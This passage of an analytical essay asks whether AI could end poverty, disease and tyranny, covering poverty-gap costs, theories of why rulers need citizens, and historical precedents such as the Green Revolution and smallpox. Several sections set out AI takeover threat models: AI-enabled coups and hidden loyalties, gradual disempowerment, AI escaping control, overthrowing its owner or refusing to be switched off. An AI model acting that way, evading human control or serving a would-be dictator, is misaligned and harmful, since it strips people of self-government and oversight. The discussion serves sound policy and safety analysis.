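But that treats the 20% as growth per person. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, puts population growth in countries with high poverty rates at nearly 2.5% a year. If the 20% is growth in total output, income per person grows by about 17% a year (1.20/1.025), and the same rise takes about 12 years. A five-year rise would require income per person to grow by about 45% a year. Amodei's range is therefore somewhat optimistic even on his own assumption, though 12 years would still be very fast. If total output grew by 10% a year, close to China's rate during its boom, the rise would take about 26 years.

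If everyone's income were multiplied by 6.5, anyone now living on more than 46 cents a day would cross the $3-a-day poverty line, which would nearly end extreme poverty. But the growth might come from mines and data centres that employ few people and send their profits abroad. Measured income per person would then rise about as much, while most villagers' incomes would hardly change.

On current trends, by contrast, Mahler finds that the share of people in extreme poverty will rise from about 10% to 15% by 2050. Of the 43 countries not on course to bring their own rate down to 10% by then, 33 suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. AI might help an honest finance ministry manage its debts, but it's harder to see how it would end the war in Sudan.

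### What ending extreme poverty would cost

The poverty gap is the amount of money that would bring everyone exactly up to the poverty line. Our World in Data's *Poverty gap index at $3 a day* (2026) defines the corresponding index as the share of people in poverty multiplied by their average shortfall, as a percentage of the line. If the 811 million people below $3 a day fall short of it by a third on average, which is an assumption but a plausible one, each needs another $1 a day:

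811 million × $1 × 365 ≈ $296 billion a year

That is a third of the $890 billion that would be needed if they had no income at all, and about 0.15% of world output. All figures are adjusted for local prices. By this measure, extreme poverty is already much more a problem of distribution than of production.

In practice, ending extreme poverty would cost more, because nobody knows exactly how poor each household is. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Wager and colleagues, 2026) uses surveys from 34 countries, where 76% of the world's poorest people live, to design cash payments based on things officials can check, such as what a house is made of. Some money would still go to people who don't need it. Cutting the poverty rate to 1% in these countries would cost $211 billion a year, four times what the same reduction in the poverty gap would cost with perfect information.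 The estimate for the whole world is $304 billion at market exchange rates, or 0.28% of world output.

Those figures use the old poverty line of $2.15 a day. In the 34 countries, using the $3 line raises the cost by 64%. If the same holds elsewhere, the world total is about $500 billion, or 0.46% of output, roughly a fifth of what the world spends on alcoholic drinks. Most poor countries couldn't pay for this themselves, so much of the money would have to come from abroad. Even at the lower line, it would take 16% of national output in the average country studied.

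Optimists can reply that if the world were far richer, even slight generosity would be enough. If world output grew tenfold and the number of poor people stayed the same, the cost would fall from 0.46% of output to less than 0.05%. People might not need to become more generous. Rich countries' foreign aid came to 0.21% of world output in 2023. If they kept giving that share and all of it went to the poorest people as cash, output would only have to grow about 2.2 times to cover the cost.

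This argument about cost is strong, and it holds even if wages collapse. If the 3.7 billion people who now live on less than $8.30 a day lost all their income, giving each of them $3 a day would cost about $4 trillion a year. That is 2% of today's output, or 0.2% of output ten times as large.

But the cost is already small, and the world has not paid it. Much foreign aid goes to other purposes, and Sahoo and colleagues note that aid has fallen sharply since 2023. They also cite a survey in which 73.5% of people in nine rich countries supported giving 0.5% of national output to poor countries, so public support is evidently not enough to secure the money. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that large, lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones have little precedent, and that countries that escaped poverty have tended to rely on trade.

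Growth through trade also gave poor people something that others wanted to buy. If machines ended that demand, poor people's income would depend on foreign governments or wealthy owners choosing to pay it every year. A worker who loses a job can look for another, but a family living on a foreign transfer may have no other income if the donor country elects a government that cancels it.

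## Theories of political power: would rulers still need the people?

Rulers have always needed people to pay taxes, grow food, fight and staff offices, and several theories trace political rights largely to this need. If these theories are right, a ruler served by AI would have less reason to share wealth or tolerate opposition. If machines did most of the work, citizens might depend on their governments much as a family living on foreign transfers depends on people who get nothing from it in return.

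### Why rulers have needed people

During the nineteenth century, the elites of most Western countries gave the vote to poorer people, who then used it to tax those elites. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elites did this to prevent revolution. Promising higher wages or welfare wouldn't have been enough, because an elite could break its promise once the threat of revolt had passed. The vote was harder to take back, so it made the promise of redistribution believable.

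For example, suppose a country produces 100 a year, and ordinary people get 40 of it. A revolution would destroy 30 and leave them the other 70, but they can threaten to revolt only about one year in ten, when the army is weak. If the elite gives them an extra 35 only in those years, they average 43.5, which is less than the 70 they would get from a revolution. If they can vote themselves the extra 35 every year, they get 75. The elite keeps 25, which is better than losing everything.

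The timing of some reforms fits this theory. Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all became more democratic after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, as Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out. But elites can also overthrow democracies. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that the rich have more reason to do so when inequality is high, because they have more to lose from redistribution. That is worrying if automation makes incomes as unequal as Trammell and Patel expect.

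Selectorate theory focuses on how many supporters a leader needs. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate as everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest group that can keep the leader in power. A leader with $1 billion to spend and a coalition of 100 generals and officials can give each of them $10 million. The same money would give a coalition of a million voters only $1,000 each, and spending it on hospitals everybody uses will probably win more support. So leaders with small coalitions tend to hand out private rewards, while those with large ones have to provide good public services.

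Citizens are in a weaker position when their government's money doesn't come from their work. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, find that when revolution threatens, leaders with revenue from oil or foreign aid tend to restrict things that help people organise, such as free assembly, while leaders who depend on their citizens' work for revenue are more likely to offer concessions. Political scientists call a country that lives off income such as oil revenue or foreign aid a rentier state.

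### How AI could end the dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen if AI took over the things citizens do for the state. Taxes are the simplest case. A government that taxes wages collects more when its people are healthy and well educated. If machines produced most of the wealth, the government could tax the companies that own them, and schools would add little revenue.

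Soldiers and police can refuse to shoot, and they have families, so a government that mistreats the population risks losing its own forces. Autonomous weapons would have no moral objections and no relatives in the population. Officials and judges use their own judgement when they apply the law, and some of them delay or leak orders they think are wrong, which an AI system would do only if its designers had built it to.

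Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between explicit controls, such as voting, and the implicit control people have because the state cannot work without them. Elections could continue after people lost this implicit control, but a government that ignored the result would no longer have to fear a general strike or a mutiny. In the example above, suppose AI-run police cut the chance of a successful revolution to 5%, and failed rebels end up with nothing. Revolution would then be worth 3.5 to the people on average (5% of 70), far less than the 40 they already have. So the elite could refuse them the vote and also cut their income.

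Being needed doesn't guarantee people rights. Slave owners depended on the work of slaves, who had no rights because they couldn't safely refuse to do it. Governments also sometimes support people whose work they don't need. Pensioners in rich democracies produce little, yet they receive a great deal of public money because they vote. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves, and nobody has seen how long voting rights last when almost no one's work is needed.

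AI would also make rulers dependent in new ways. A dictator with a robot army would need engineers to maintain it, power stations to run it and probably foreign factories to make its chips. The people doing this work could bargain with him, but they would be few, and he could make them rich. Even this dependence would end if the machines could repair and replace themselves.

### Three arguments from 2025

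The writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the problem the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that many economists think comes from oil and minerals. They argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people largely because the investment pays. Once investing in AI pays better, they say, the incentive to fund schools, salaries and welfare disappears, even if nobody in power wishes people harm. They expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse, because oil runs out and still takes people to extract. They also doubt that a basic income would be safe, since a country that taxed its AI companies heavily to pay for one might fall behind its rivals.

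*Position* (2026) concludes that governments should pass a tax on the use of AI before they lose their reason to. This is sensible if the theory is right, but the paper also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had about the same resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. Each country had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

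Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats the rulers faced. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion and had to win people over. This makes the oil precedent less gloomy, but it offers little reassurance about AI, since a ruler with good enough surveillance and drones would have little to fear from rebels.

A more basic objection is that the resource curse may hardly exist, at least in politics. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the link between oil and autocracy comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America have become democratic since the early 1980s, and oil may have helped some new democracies survive. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and remained democracies. Norway, already a stable democracy when it found oil, built a fund now worth more than $300,000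 per citizen.

These cases are good evidence that outside income doesn't doom a country with strong institutions. They are much weaker evidence that a country would be safe with AI, because oil replaces taxpayers, but every oil state has still needed human soldiers, police and clerks.

Kulveit and colleagues think that even the powerful could lose control. In their account, companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that let AI decide, and states that rely on human officials and officers fall behind states that don't. Each step looks reasonable to whoever takes it. Citizens might at first enjoy less crime, less petty corruption and better services while gradually losing influence over their government. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming.

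They also argue that one institution may fail to correct another. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the state can tax the AI's owners and pay everyone an income. But citizens would lose the power they had when the state needed their taxes, and would depend on the state for their income. Giving people a permanent legal share in the machines would be safer than an annual grant, though a government that nobody could resist could confiscate the shares.

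Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He says that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, whereas in reality people notice what is happening, form movements and fight over it. He thinks fear of superintelligence could itself cause a social upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives. His paper also repeats the historian Alex Roland's point that a new technology makes something possible, but people decide whether to do it.

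This is a strong objection to calling the slide inevitable. But the timing of the backlash matters a great deal, because a strike against automation works only while employers still need the strikers. If people wait until the harm is obvious, they may have lost the means to resist. Kulveit and colleagues would add that a country that resists may end up weaker than one that doesn't.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more deliberate threat, the use of AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed many others to help or at least stand aside, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plan. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and advisers, and obeyed only a small group, that group could seize power without wide support. They think this could happen even in established democracies. They want rules that stop AI from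 serving one person's ambitions, independent checks for hidden loyalties in AI systems, and access to the strongest systems for more than one group.

The danger depends on one group having far better AI than everyone else, and rivals have so far tended to catch up quickly. Armies also change slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor might point out. Some readers worried that a president who took the argument seriously might put his own allies in charge of supervising AI companies, or race even harder to keep a rival from gaining that lead first.

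| | Who gains power? | How does it happen? | Does anyone have to intend it? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intelligence curse | States and companies that own AI | They stop investing in people who bring them no return | No | Strong democracy, and technology that keeps people useful |
| Gradual disempowerment | Possibly no human at all | Competition rewards those who hand decisions to AI | No | Limits on AI's role, agreed between countries |
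| AI-enabled coups | A small group | Obedient machines replace the people who might have refused | Yes | Checks on whom AI obeys, and shared access |

The three arguments share a premise but can call for opposite remedies. Putting AI under tight central control might slow a drift towards letting machines make decisions, but it could also give a would-be dictator the control he needs. Spreading AI widely makes a coup harder but also intensifies competition.

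### Why such a regime might last

Dictatorships have always ended sooner or later. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth. So the greatest danger to dictators has been the people they rely on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a dictator would no longer need those people if AI loyal to him could run the state. This could produce lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse.

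AI could protect a regime against revolt in the same way, and also by finding the organisers early. Succession also threatens regimes. Ageing rulers lose power as officials start to court possible heirs, and some regimes change course soon after the leader dies, as Spain did after Franco's death in 1975. But machines could go on enforcing a ruler's instructions after his death. If Amodei is right that AI could double the human lifespan, dictators could also use the same medicine to live longer and delay succession.

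Repression has also hurt autocracies' economies, because modern industry needs educated people who can share ideas. If machines did the research, censorship would do much less economic harm.

A regime could last much longer if AI reduced the domestic threats to it. Suppose a regime has a 3% chance each year of falling to insiders, 1% of falling to a revolt, 0.8% of breaking up over the succession and 0.2% of losing a war. The total is 5%, so it lasts 20 years on average (1/0.05). If AI halves the three domestic risks, the total falls to 2.6% and the average rises to about 38 years. If AI removes them completely, only the 0.2% risk from war remains, and the average rises to 500 years.

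But AI would also bring new risks. If there were a further 1% chance each year that hackers, a faulty update or the machines themselves brought the regime down, its average lifespan would fall from 500 years to about 83. The few people who controlled the AI could still quarrel. Very long lock-in therefore requires that the machines stay obedient through every upgrade and that no foreign power is strong enough to intervene. Nobody has shown that either is likely, but no earlier technology made such lock-in possible.

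### Amodei's case for democracy

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei accepts that AI does not naturally favour democracy, but describes how people could make it do so. Under his plan, a coalition of democracies would stay ahead in powerful AI by securing its own supply of chips and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority. It would also share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy, until the remaining autocracies found it better to join than to compete.

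Amodei then expects AI to weaken dictators from within. Dictators depend on keeping people from finding out how many others also oppose the regime. Suppose each of 1,000 people would join a protest if at least 500 others did. All 1,000 hate the ruler, but if each believes that only 100 others do, everyone stays at home. Free information could correct this mistake. Amodei imagines that everybody might carry an AI as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, and that dictators couldn't block it. He also expects better health and education to reduce support for authoritarian leaders.

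AI could also make existing democracies work better. Amodei suggests it could help courts treat similar cases alike, monitor the police for rights violations, and find compromises among citizens who disagree. An AI that knew the rules could help people get every benefit they are legally entitled to, reducing the cynicism that poor services create. These ideas are probably the most achievable part of his case, because they don't require anyone to defeat a dictator. He admits they are vague and may be unrealistically utopian.

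The hope about dissidents has two weaknesses. A ruler could use his own AI to read everyone's messages and identify his opponents before they learn about one another. The more serious weakness is that he could automate the police. Popović's movement worked hard to win over the police, many of whom stood aside when crowds stormed parliament in October 2000. If the police had been machines, the crowds might have lost even if they all knew how unpopular Milošević was. An AI adviser would therefore help dissidents most before a regime had automated its security forces.

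Voters in a democracy may also be vulnerable to manipulation. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models leaders who need majority support and can use AI to change people's opinions cheaply. A single group in power tends to push the public towards an even split, because it then needs to persuade only a few people to win a majority for a new policy. When two groups compete, each may instead try to unite the public behind its own position, so that its rival can't easily shift the majority back. In both cases, leaders would be shaping the opinions that are supposed to constrain them.

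### Amodei's warnings about the seizure of power

By 2026 Amodei was writing more about how AI could destroy democracy than about how it could help. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he lists four tools that worry him: swarms of armed drones, surveillance that could identify everyone who disagrees with the government, personalised propaganda, and AI advice on strategy. He argues that the need for humans to carry out orders limits how cruel today's autocrats can be.

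Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, which combines advanced AI, autocratic rule and a surveillance state. Democracies that are strong in AI come second, followed by undemocratic countries that host large data centres and might seize them. AI companies come fourth. They control the data centres and the expertise, and some have tens or hundreds of millions of daily users, whom they could try to brainwash, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei told an interviewer he was uncomfortable with how power had concentrated in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

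Amodei also worries about concentrated wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune equaled about 2% of American output at its peak, and Elon Musk's already exceeded that share when Amodei wrote. Amodei expects AI to create personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars. Their owners could control policy without a coup, because democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and AI could end that need.

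A balance of power between countries would not necessarily protect the people inside them. Amodei imagines several blocs, each with AI too strong for the others to defeat and each repressing its own population.

In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) found Amodei's remedies more worth reading than his warnings. Amodei would refuse to sell chips to China and forbid democratic governments from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He wants the use of a drone army to require the cooperation of more than a handful of people, and he thinks AI companies need much closer scrutiny than ordinary corporate governance provides.

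Amodei's two essays are harder to reconcile than he suggests. His hopes depend on democracies getting the most powerful AI first, but he also explains how such AI could stop them from being democracies. He acknowledges this danger, comparing a democracy's AI to an immune system that can attack the body it protects. But the safeguards have to be in place before the weapons are, and governments in a race have a strong reason to build the weapons first.

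### Rule by a benevolent machine

Even a superintelligence that ruled everyone kindly and well would effectively be a despot if people could not remove or restrain it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time. On his view, people ruled by such a superintelligence would lack freedom even if it never mistreated them.

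A defender could reply that the machine might be unable to become cruel, and that people already live under constitutions they can't easily change without usually feeling enslaved by them. The comparison is fair if the machine does only a few things, such as preventing wars, and leaves the rest to people. It is much less convincing if the machine decides everything, because people can amend a constitution and they interpret it themselves.

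They would also have trouble telling whether the machine was still benevolent. In a chapter of the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bertsou and colleagues find that rule by experts and rule by algorithms both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but that AI can make decisions harder to understand and challenge. A superintelligence could presumably explain itself very well, but people could check the explanation only by asking another machine.

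Amodei worries about a milder version in which nobody seizes power. People might follow an AI's advice about what to do and say at every moment, and live well without much freedom or any pride in what they had done. This wouldn't be despotism as long as they could stop listening. Similarly, a ruling machine would be closer to a very capable civil service than to a despot if a majority could vote to switch it off and it would comply. If they couldn't switch it off, the Singularity might end poverty and disease but leave all of humanity under a despot, although many people might think that worthwhile.

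### AI that escapes human control

All of this assumes that AI does what somebody wants. If a superintelligence pursued its own goals and killed everyone, human poverty, disease and tyranny would end only because no humans were left. Other species might or might not survive, since the AI could leave forests alone or cover them with solar panels.

If people survived, however, those problems would remain. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons and do nearly all the work. They become the main consumers, so the economy mostly serves them. Eventually they outnumber human voters. Humans who didn't own robots would be poor and politically powerless in an extremely rich world.

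Even a dictator has reason to be careful about replacing his generals with AI that he doesn't fully understand, because he might lose control of it. He would no longer risk a military coup, but the AI might overthrow him instead. Alignment research could remove that risk, but if it only makes AI obey its owners, it also makes AI more useful to a dictator.

Developers could instead build AI that refuses to help anyone seize power, much as a decent soldier refuses to fire on a crowd. This would restore some of the protection that people lose when machines replace soldiers. But somebody has to decide which orders the AI should refuse, and a ruler who controlled its training could make it obey all of his orders.

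## The historical record of earlier technologies

Earlier inventions changed how much people earned, how long they lived and who ruled them, though none produced an economy where machines do nearly all the work. Historians and economists have measured some of these changes fairly well. The time between an invention and its benefits varied enormously. Vaccination took 181 years to rid the world of smallpox, while new varieties of wheat covered about two-thirds of South Asia's wheat fields within roughly 12 years of arriving.

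### Wages in industrial Britain

Between 1780 and 1840, as steam engines and cotton mills spread, output per British worker rose by 46% but the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. Allen (2009) named the first period *Engels' pause*, after Friedrich Engels, who complained in 1845 that factory owners were growing rich on their workers' misery.

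Allen took these figures from other historians' estimates and built an economic model to explain them. New machinery raised the return on capital from about 10% a year to more than 20%. But the country needed a huge amount of capital to use the new methods, including houses and streets for the growing towns. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money had to come from landowners and capitalists. Profits rose from about 20% of national income to more than 40%, and the capitalists invested part of the increase. By about 1850 the country had enough capital for the new methods, and wages started to rise with output.

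In Allen's account, the inventions could not be put to use until enough capital had accumulated, and wages lagged behind output in the meantime. Population growth prolonged the lag. When Allen ran his model without population growth, wages nearly kept up with output. He set the model to match the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it got the timing of the changes in between roughly right, which is decent evidence for it.

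The size of the pause is disputed. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) used newer estimates of output and found that output per worker rose only 16% between 1770 and 1820, while wages rose 12%. Two rival estimates put wage growth between 1780 and 1840 at 35% and 46.5%, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them. He also found that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, and that profits grew mainly at the expense of rents.

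Real wages could lag behind output without labour's share of income falling because workers spent most of their pay on things like food, not on the goods Britain was getting better at making. Cotton cloth became much cheaper, and merchants exported a lot of it. An employer had to sell more cloth than before to pay the same wage, but that wage bought the worker no more bread. Something similar could happen with AI if it makes software and entertainment nearly free while rent and food stay expensive.

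Crafts adds that the population was growing by 1.13% a year, more than twice as fast as the earlier economy could bear without wages falling. On the old pattern, wages would have dropped by about a quarter by 1820, so even a small rise was quite an achievement. He concludes that economists who want an example of labour-saving technology badly hurting labour's share "must look elsewhere". This weakens the British case as a warning about inequality. But wages did not begin their long climb until about 1840, so the case still shows that several decades of famous inventions can do very little for ordinary living standards.

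### The Green Revolution

In the 1960s plant breeders released new varieties of rice, wheat and maize that produced far more grain, and over the following decades they released higher-yielding varieties of other crops. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimates that these varieties raised food crop yields in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010.

To separate the effect of new seeds from everything else, "Two Blades of Grass" uses the fact that breeders released varieties of different crops in different years. In 90 countries, it compares crops that had new varieties with crops in the same country that didn't yet have them, because good weather or a better government would have helped both. It then uses what each country grew before 1965 to work out how much that country stood to gain, and compares this with its later growth. The paper estimates that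 delaying the Green Revolution by ten years would have cut income per person in 2010 by 17%, or $1,273, and by $392 in today's least developed countries. The total loss across the years would have been about $83 trillion, roughly a year of world output.

The yield estimate is more reliable than the income estimate. Many of the countries that grew rice were in Asia, where other conditions also improved after 1965, and it is hard to exclude all the effects of those improvements from the comparison. Gollin and colleagues also measured income per person rather than the number of people in poverty. But cheaper food and higher farm output help poor people more directly than most growth, so this is probably the best example of a technology reducing poverty on a large scale.

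The gains from the new seeds depended on fertiliser, water and earlier research. Older varieties of wheat and rice grew tall and fell over when farmers used a lot of fertiliser. The new ones were short and stiff enough to carry heavy heads of grain, but farmers had to have the fertiliser, and the early gains were greatest on irrigated land. Breeders could move quickly on rice, wheat and maize because laboratories in rich countries had studied those crops for decades. Breeders knew much less about cassava, sorghum and millet, and countries that depended on those crops gained later and less.

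Unusually, foundations and aid agencies paid for the breeding, through international research centres such as the rice institute that opened in the Philippines in 1960. They acted out of both charity and fear of communist revolutions in the countryside. The centres gave their varieties away, and farmers could share seed from their own harvests with their neighbours. The same plants might have spread more slowly if a company had held the patents and sold fresh seed each year.

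Gollin and colleagues found that the Green Revolution had two side effects that pessimists had not expected. Families had fewer children as incomes rose, so delaying it by ten years would have left the developing world with 223 million more people in 2010. Farmers also used less land overall than they would have otherwise, which spared some forests.

### Eradicating smallpox

Edward Jenner introduced vaccination against smallpox in 1796 and believed it could eliminate the disease. The last naturally occurring outbreak was in Somalia in October 1977. According to *40 Years without Smallpox*, smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, although the vaccine was already over a hundred years old when the century began.

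*Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the official history of the smallpox eradication campaign, attributes the delay partly to the vaccine and partly to governments. Vaccinations often failed in hot climates, and many health services couldn't keep up a campaign for long. The World Health Assembly, in which governments set the WHO's policy, decided to eradicate the disease in 1959 but provided very little money. In 1966 it approved $2.4 million a year for a ten-year programme, with 60 votes in favour, two more than required.

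In *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), the programme's head, D. A. Henderson, describes what his staff had to add. They needed a freeze-dried vaccine that could survive a month at 37°C. A British scientist had worked out how to produce one in the 1950s, but independent tests arranged by Henderson's staff in 1967 found that perhaps 80% of the vaccine meant for the programme was seriously substandard. The staff wrote a production manual and sent experts to the laboratories. They also adopted a new forked needle that used a quarter of the usual dose. A vaccinator could learn to use it in 15 minutes and then treat 500 people a day.

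Finding the cases took more work. In India, reports from clinics passed through so many offices that they usually arrived too late. The programme therefore sent 130,000 health workers to search every village, and eventually every house, over ten-day periods. In Indonesia, one worker could cover a wide area by showing schoolchildren a picture of the rash, since children between 8 and 12 knew nearly everything that happened in their villages. Teams then vaccinated everyone near each case.

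The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $23 million a year between 1967 and 1979, according to the Center for Global Development. International donors contributed $98 million in total and the affected countries $200 million. Together, that is about one dollar for each person smallpox killed in the twentieth century. Rich countries were already spending far more on protecting themselves from smallpox than the WHO's $2.4 million a year, but before 1967 the WHO had very little money to eradicate it elsewhere.

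Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal host, the rash was obvious, people without symptoms didn't spread it, and survivors were immune for life. Earlier campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had all failed, and the malaria campaign cost more than $2.5 billion. When asked in 2012 or 2013 which disease might be eradicated next, Henderson named only guinea worm.

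### Why people began to live longer

Life expectancy in England was 37 in 1700 and is now around 80. *The Determinants of Mortality* (Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney, 2006) reviews attempts to explain such gains and divides the gains into three phases. From about 1750 to 1850, better food and rising incomes may have mattered most, though this is hotly debated. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, clean water, sewers and advice about hygiene became more important. From the 1930s, modern medicine became the main factor.

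Researchers reach these conclusions by different methods, none of them very precise. Some compare when deaths fell with when treatments became available. This showed that deaths from tuberculosis had fallen by 80% before doctors had an effective treatment. Others compare countries that had the same income at different dates. China in 2000 was about as rich as the United States in the 1880s but had the life expectancy of the United States in 1970, so something other than income must have changed. A third group uses the results of drug trials to estimate how much of the fall in deaths the drugs caused.

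| Place and period | Cause | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, late 18th to late 19th century | Better nutrition | Nearly all of the fall in deaths, by one much-disputed estimate |
| US cities, early 20th century | Clean water | 38% of the fall in deaths, or far less |
| Many countries, 1930s to 1960s | Higher income alone | About 15% of the gain in life expectancy |
| US, 20th century | Vaccines developed since the 1880s, apart from tuberculosis | At most about 3% of the fall in deaths |
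| US, 1960 to 2000 | Treatment of heart disease and strokes | Up to 47% of the gain in life expectancy |

The last figure combines two of the review's estimates. Fewer deaths from heart disease and strokes account for 70% of the gain, and medicine accounts for up to two-thirds of that. Much of the rest came from people giving up smoking, which required knowledge but no new device.

This kind of history can be uncertain even with good records, as estimates of the effect of clean water show. Cutler and Grant Miller first credited water treatment with 43% of the fall in deaths in 13 American cities. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*, studied 25 cities and found that filtering water cut infant deaths by 11 to 12%, while sewage treatment and rules for clean milk apparently had no effect. Cutler and Miller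 (2022), in a comment with the same title, corrected some mistakes in their data and lowered their estimate to 38%. They attribute much of the remaining disagreement to how each side counted city populations and years in which a filter was only partly in use.

NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, a summary of this research, reports that chlorinating water cut deaths among Black infants by 9% but had no visible effect on deaths among white infants, perhaps because Black families were less able to boil their water. Chlorine was cheap, and adding it to a city's water supply treated the water for everyone who used it.

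New medical knowledge has more often widened the health gap between rich and poor, at least at first. Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney note that English aristocrats began to outlive ordinary people only during the Enlightenment. Educated people also gave up smoking sooner than others. If AI produces health advice and treatments faster than before, Cutler and colleagues would expect the gap to grow even as everyone's health improves.

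They also doubt that economic growth improves health by itself. Across countries, economic growth and improvements in health were almost unrelated over periods of 10, 20 or 40 years between 1960 and 2000. Most of China's large reduction in infant deaths came before its economy began to grow rapidly. They think poor countries became healthier when they had institutions that could apply known methods and leaders who wanted to. Richer countries found those methods over two centuries, and poorer ones adopted many of them in a few decades, which is a hopeful precedent for any cure that AI might find.

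### The cotton gin

Before 1793, a person needed about a day to pick the seeds out of a pound of the cotton that grew best in most of the American South. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a hand-cranked machine that pulled the fibre through a comb, let one person clean about 50 pounds a day. The United States grew around 1.5 million pounds of cotton in 1790 and about 2 billion in 1860.

The cotton gin saved labour only in cleaning the cotton. Once cleaning was easy, planting and picking limited production, and people still did both by hand. Planters used enslaved people for this work and wanted more of them. The census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860, even though Congress had banned their import from 1808.

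These totals exaggerate the gin's effect, because the free population grew even faster. The change in where enslaved people lived is better evidence. In 1790, very few lived in what became Alabama and Mississippi, but by 1860 more than 870,000 did. Traders and migrating planters had moved about a million enslaved people from older states to the cotton frontier, permanently separating many families. Historians still debate whether slavery would have declined without cotton, but it would surely have been less profitable in the Deep South.

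The cotton gin was one of several causes of slavery's expansion in the American South. The federal government forced the Creek, Choctaw and other nations off the land, British mills supplied the demand for cotton, and state laws and patrols stopped enslaved workers from leaving. Economists usually expect workers to gain when an invention makes their labour more valuable, because employers have to compete for them. Enslaved workers could not change employers, so slaveholders took the gain, and the price of enslaved people rose instead of wages.

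### Radio in Germany and mobile internet

Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, claimed in 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2013), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues tested this by comparing places with strong and weak radio signals. They calculated signal strength from the position and power of each transmitter. They could also compare different kinds of programme, because control of the radio changed hands. From 1929 the government kept the Nazis off the air and broadcast political news that favoured it. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis controlled the broadcasts.

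Radio mostly hurt the Nazis until President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor, and it helped them afterwards. Without radio, they would have won an estimated 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, instead of about 18.2%. In March 1933, after only five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, they won 43.9%, and without radio they would have won about 41.0%. So Goebbels exaggerated radio's role in the Nazis' rise. He also got the order of events wrong, since Hitler became chancellor before radio began to help the Nazis.

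Adena and colleagues then looked at what happened under the dictatorship. Where the radio signal was stronger, ordinary Germans wrote more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper, and the authorities deported more Jews, mostly after denunciations by neighbours. The effect was greatest in places with a history of antisemitism, which the researchers measured partly by pogroms in 1348–50. In places with little such history, the broadcasts backfired, and there were fewer letters and deportations. This is good evidence for Toyama's amplification thesis, although radio also changed some people's views.

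The Weimar government probably thought that state control of radio would protect democracy, and for three years it did. That control then gave the Nazis a ready-made broadcasting system. Democracies that build powerful AI for surveillance or persuasion face the same problem, even if they supervise it carefully, because they cannot be sure who will win a later election.

Mobile internet is a useful modern comparison because no single broadcaster controls it. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, combined maps of mobile coverage with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. As 3G reached a region, approval of the government fell and people became more aware of real corruption, including the offshore dealings in the Panama Papers. The effect was strongest where governments censored newspapers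 and television but not the internet, and it disappeared where they censored the internet too.

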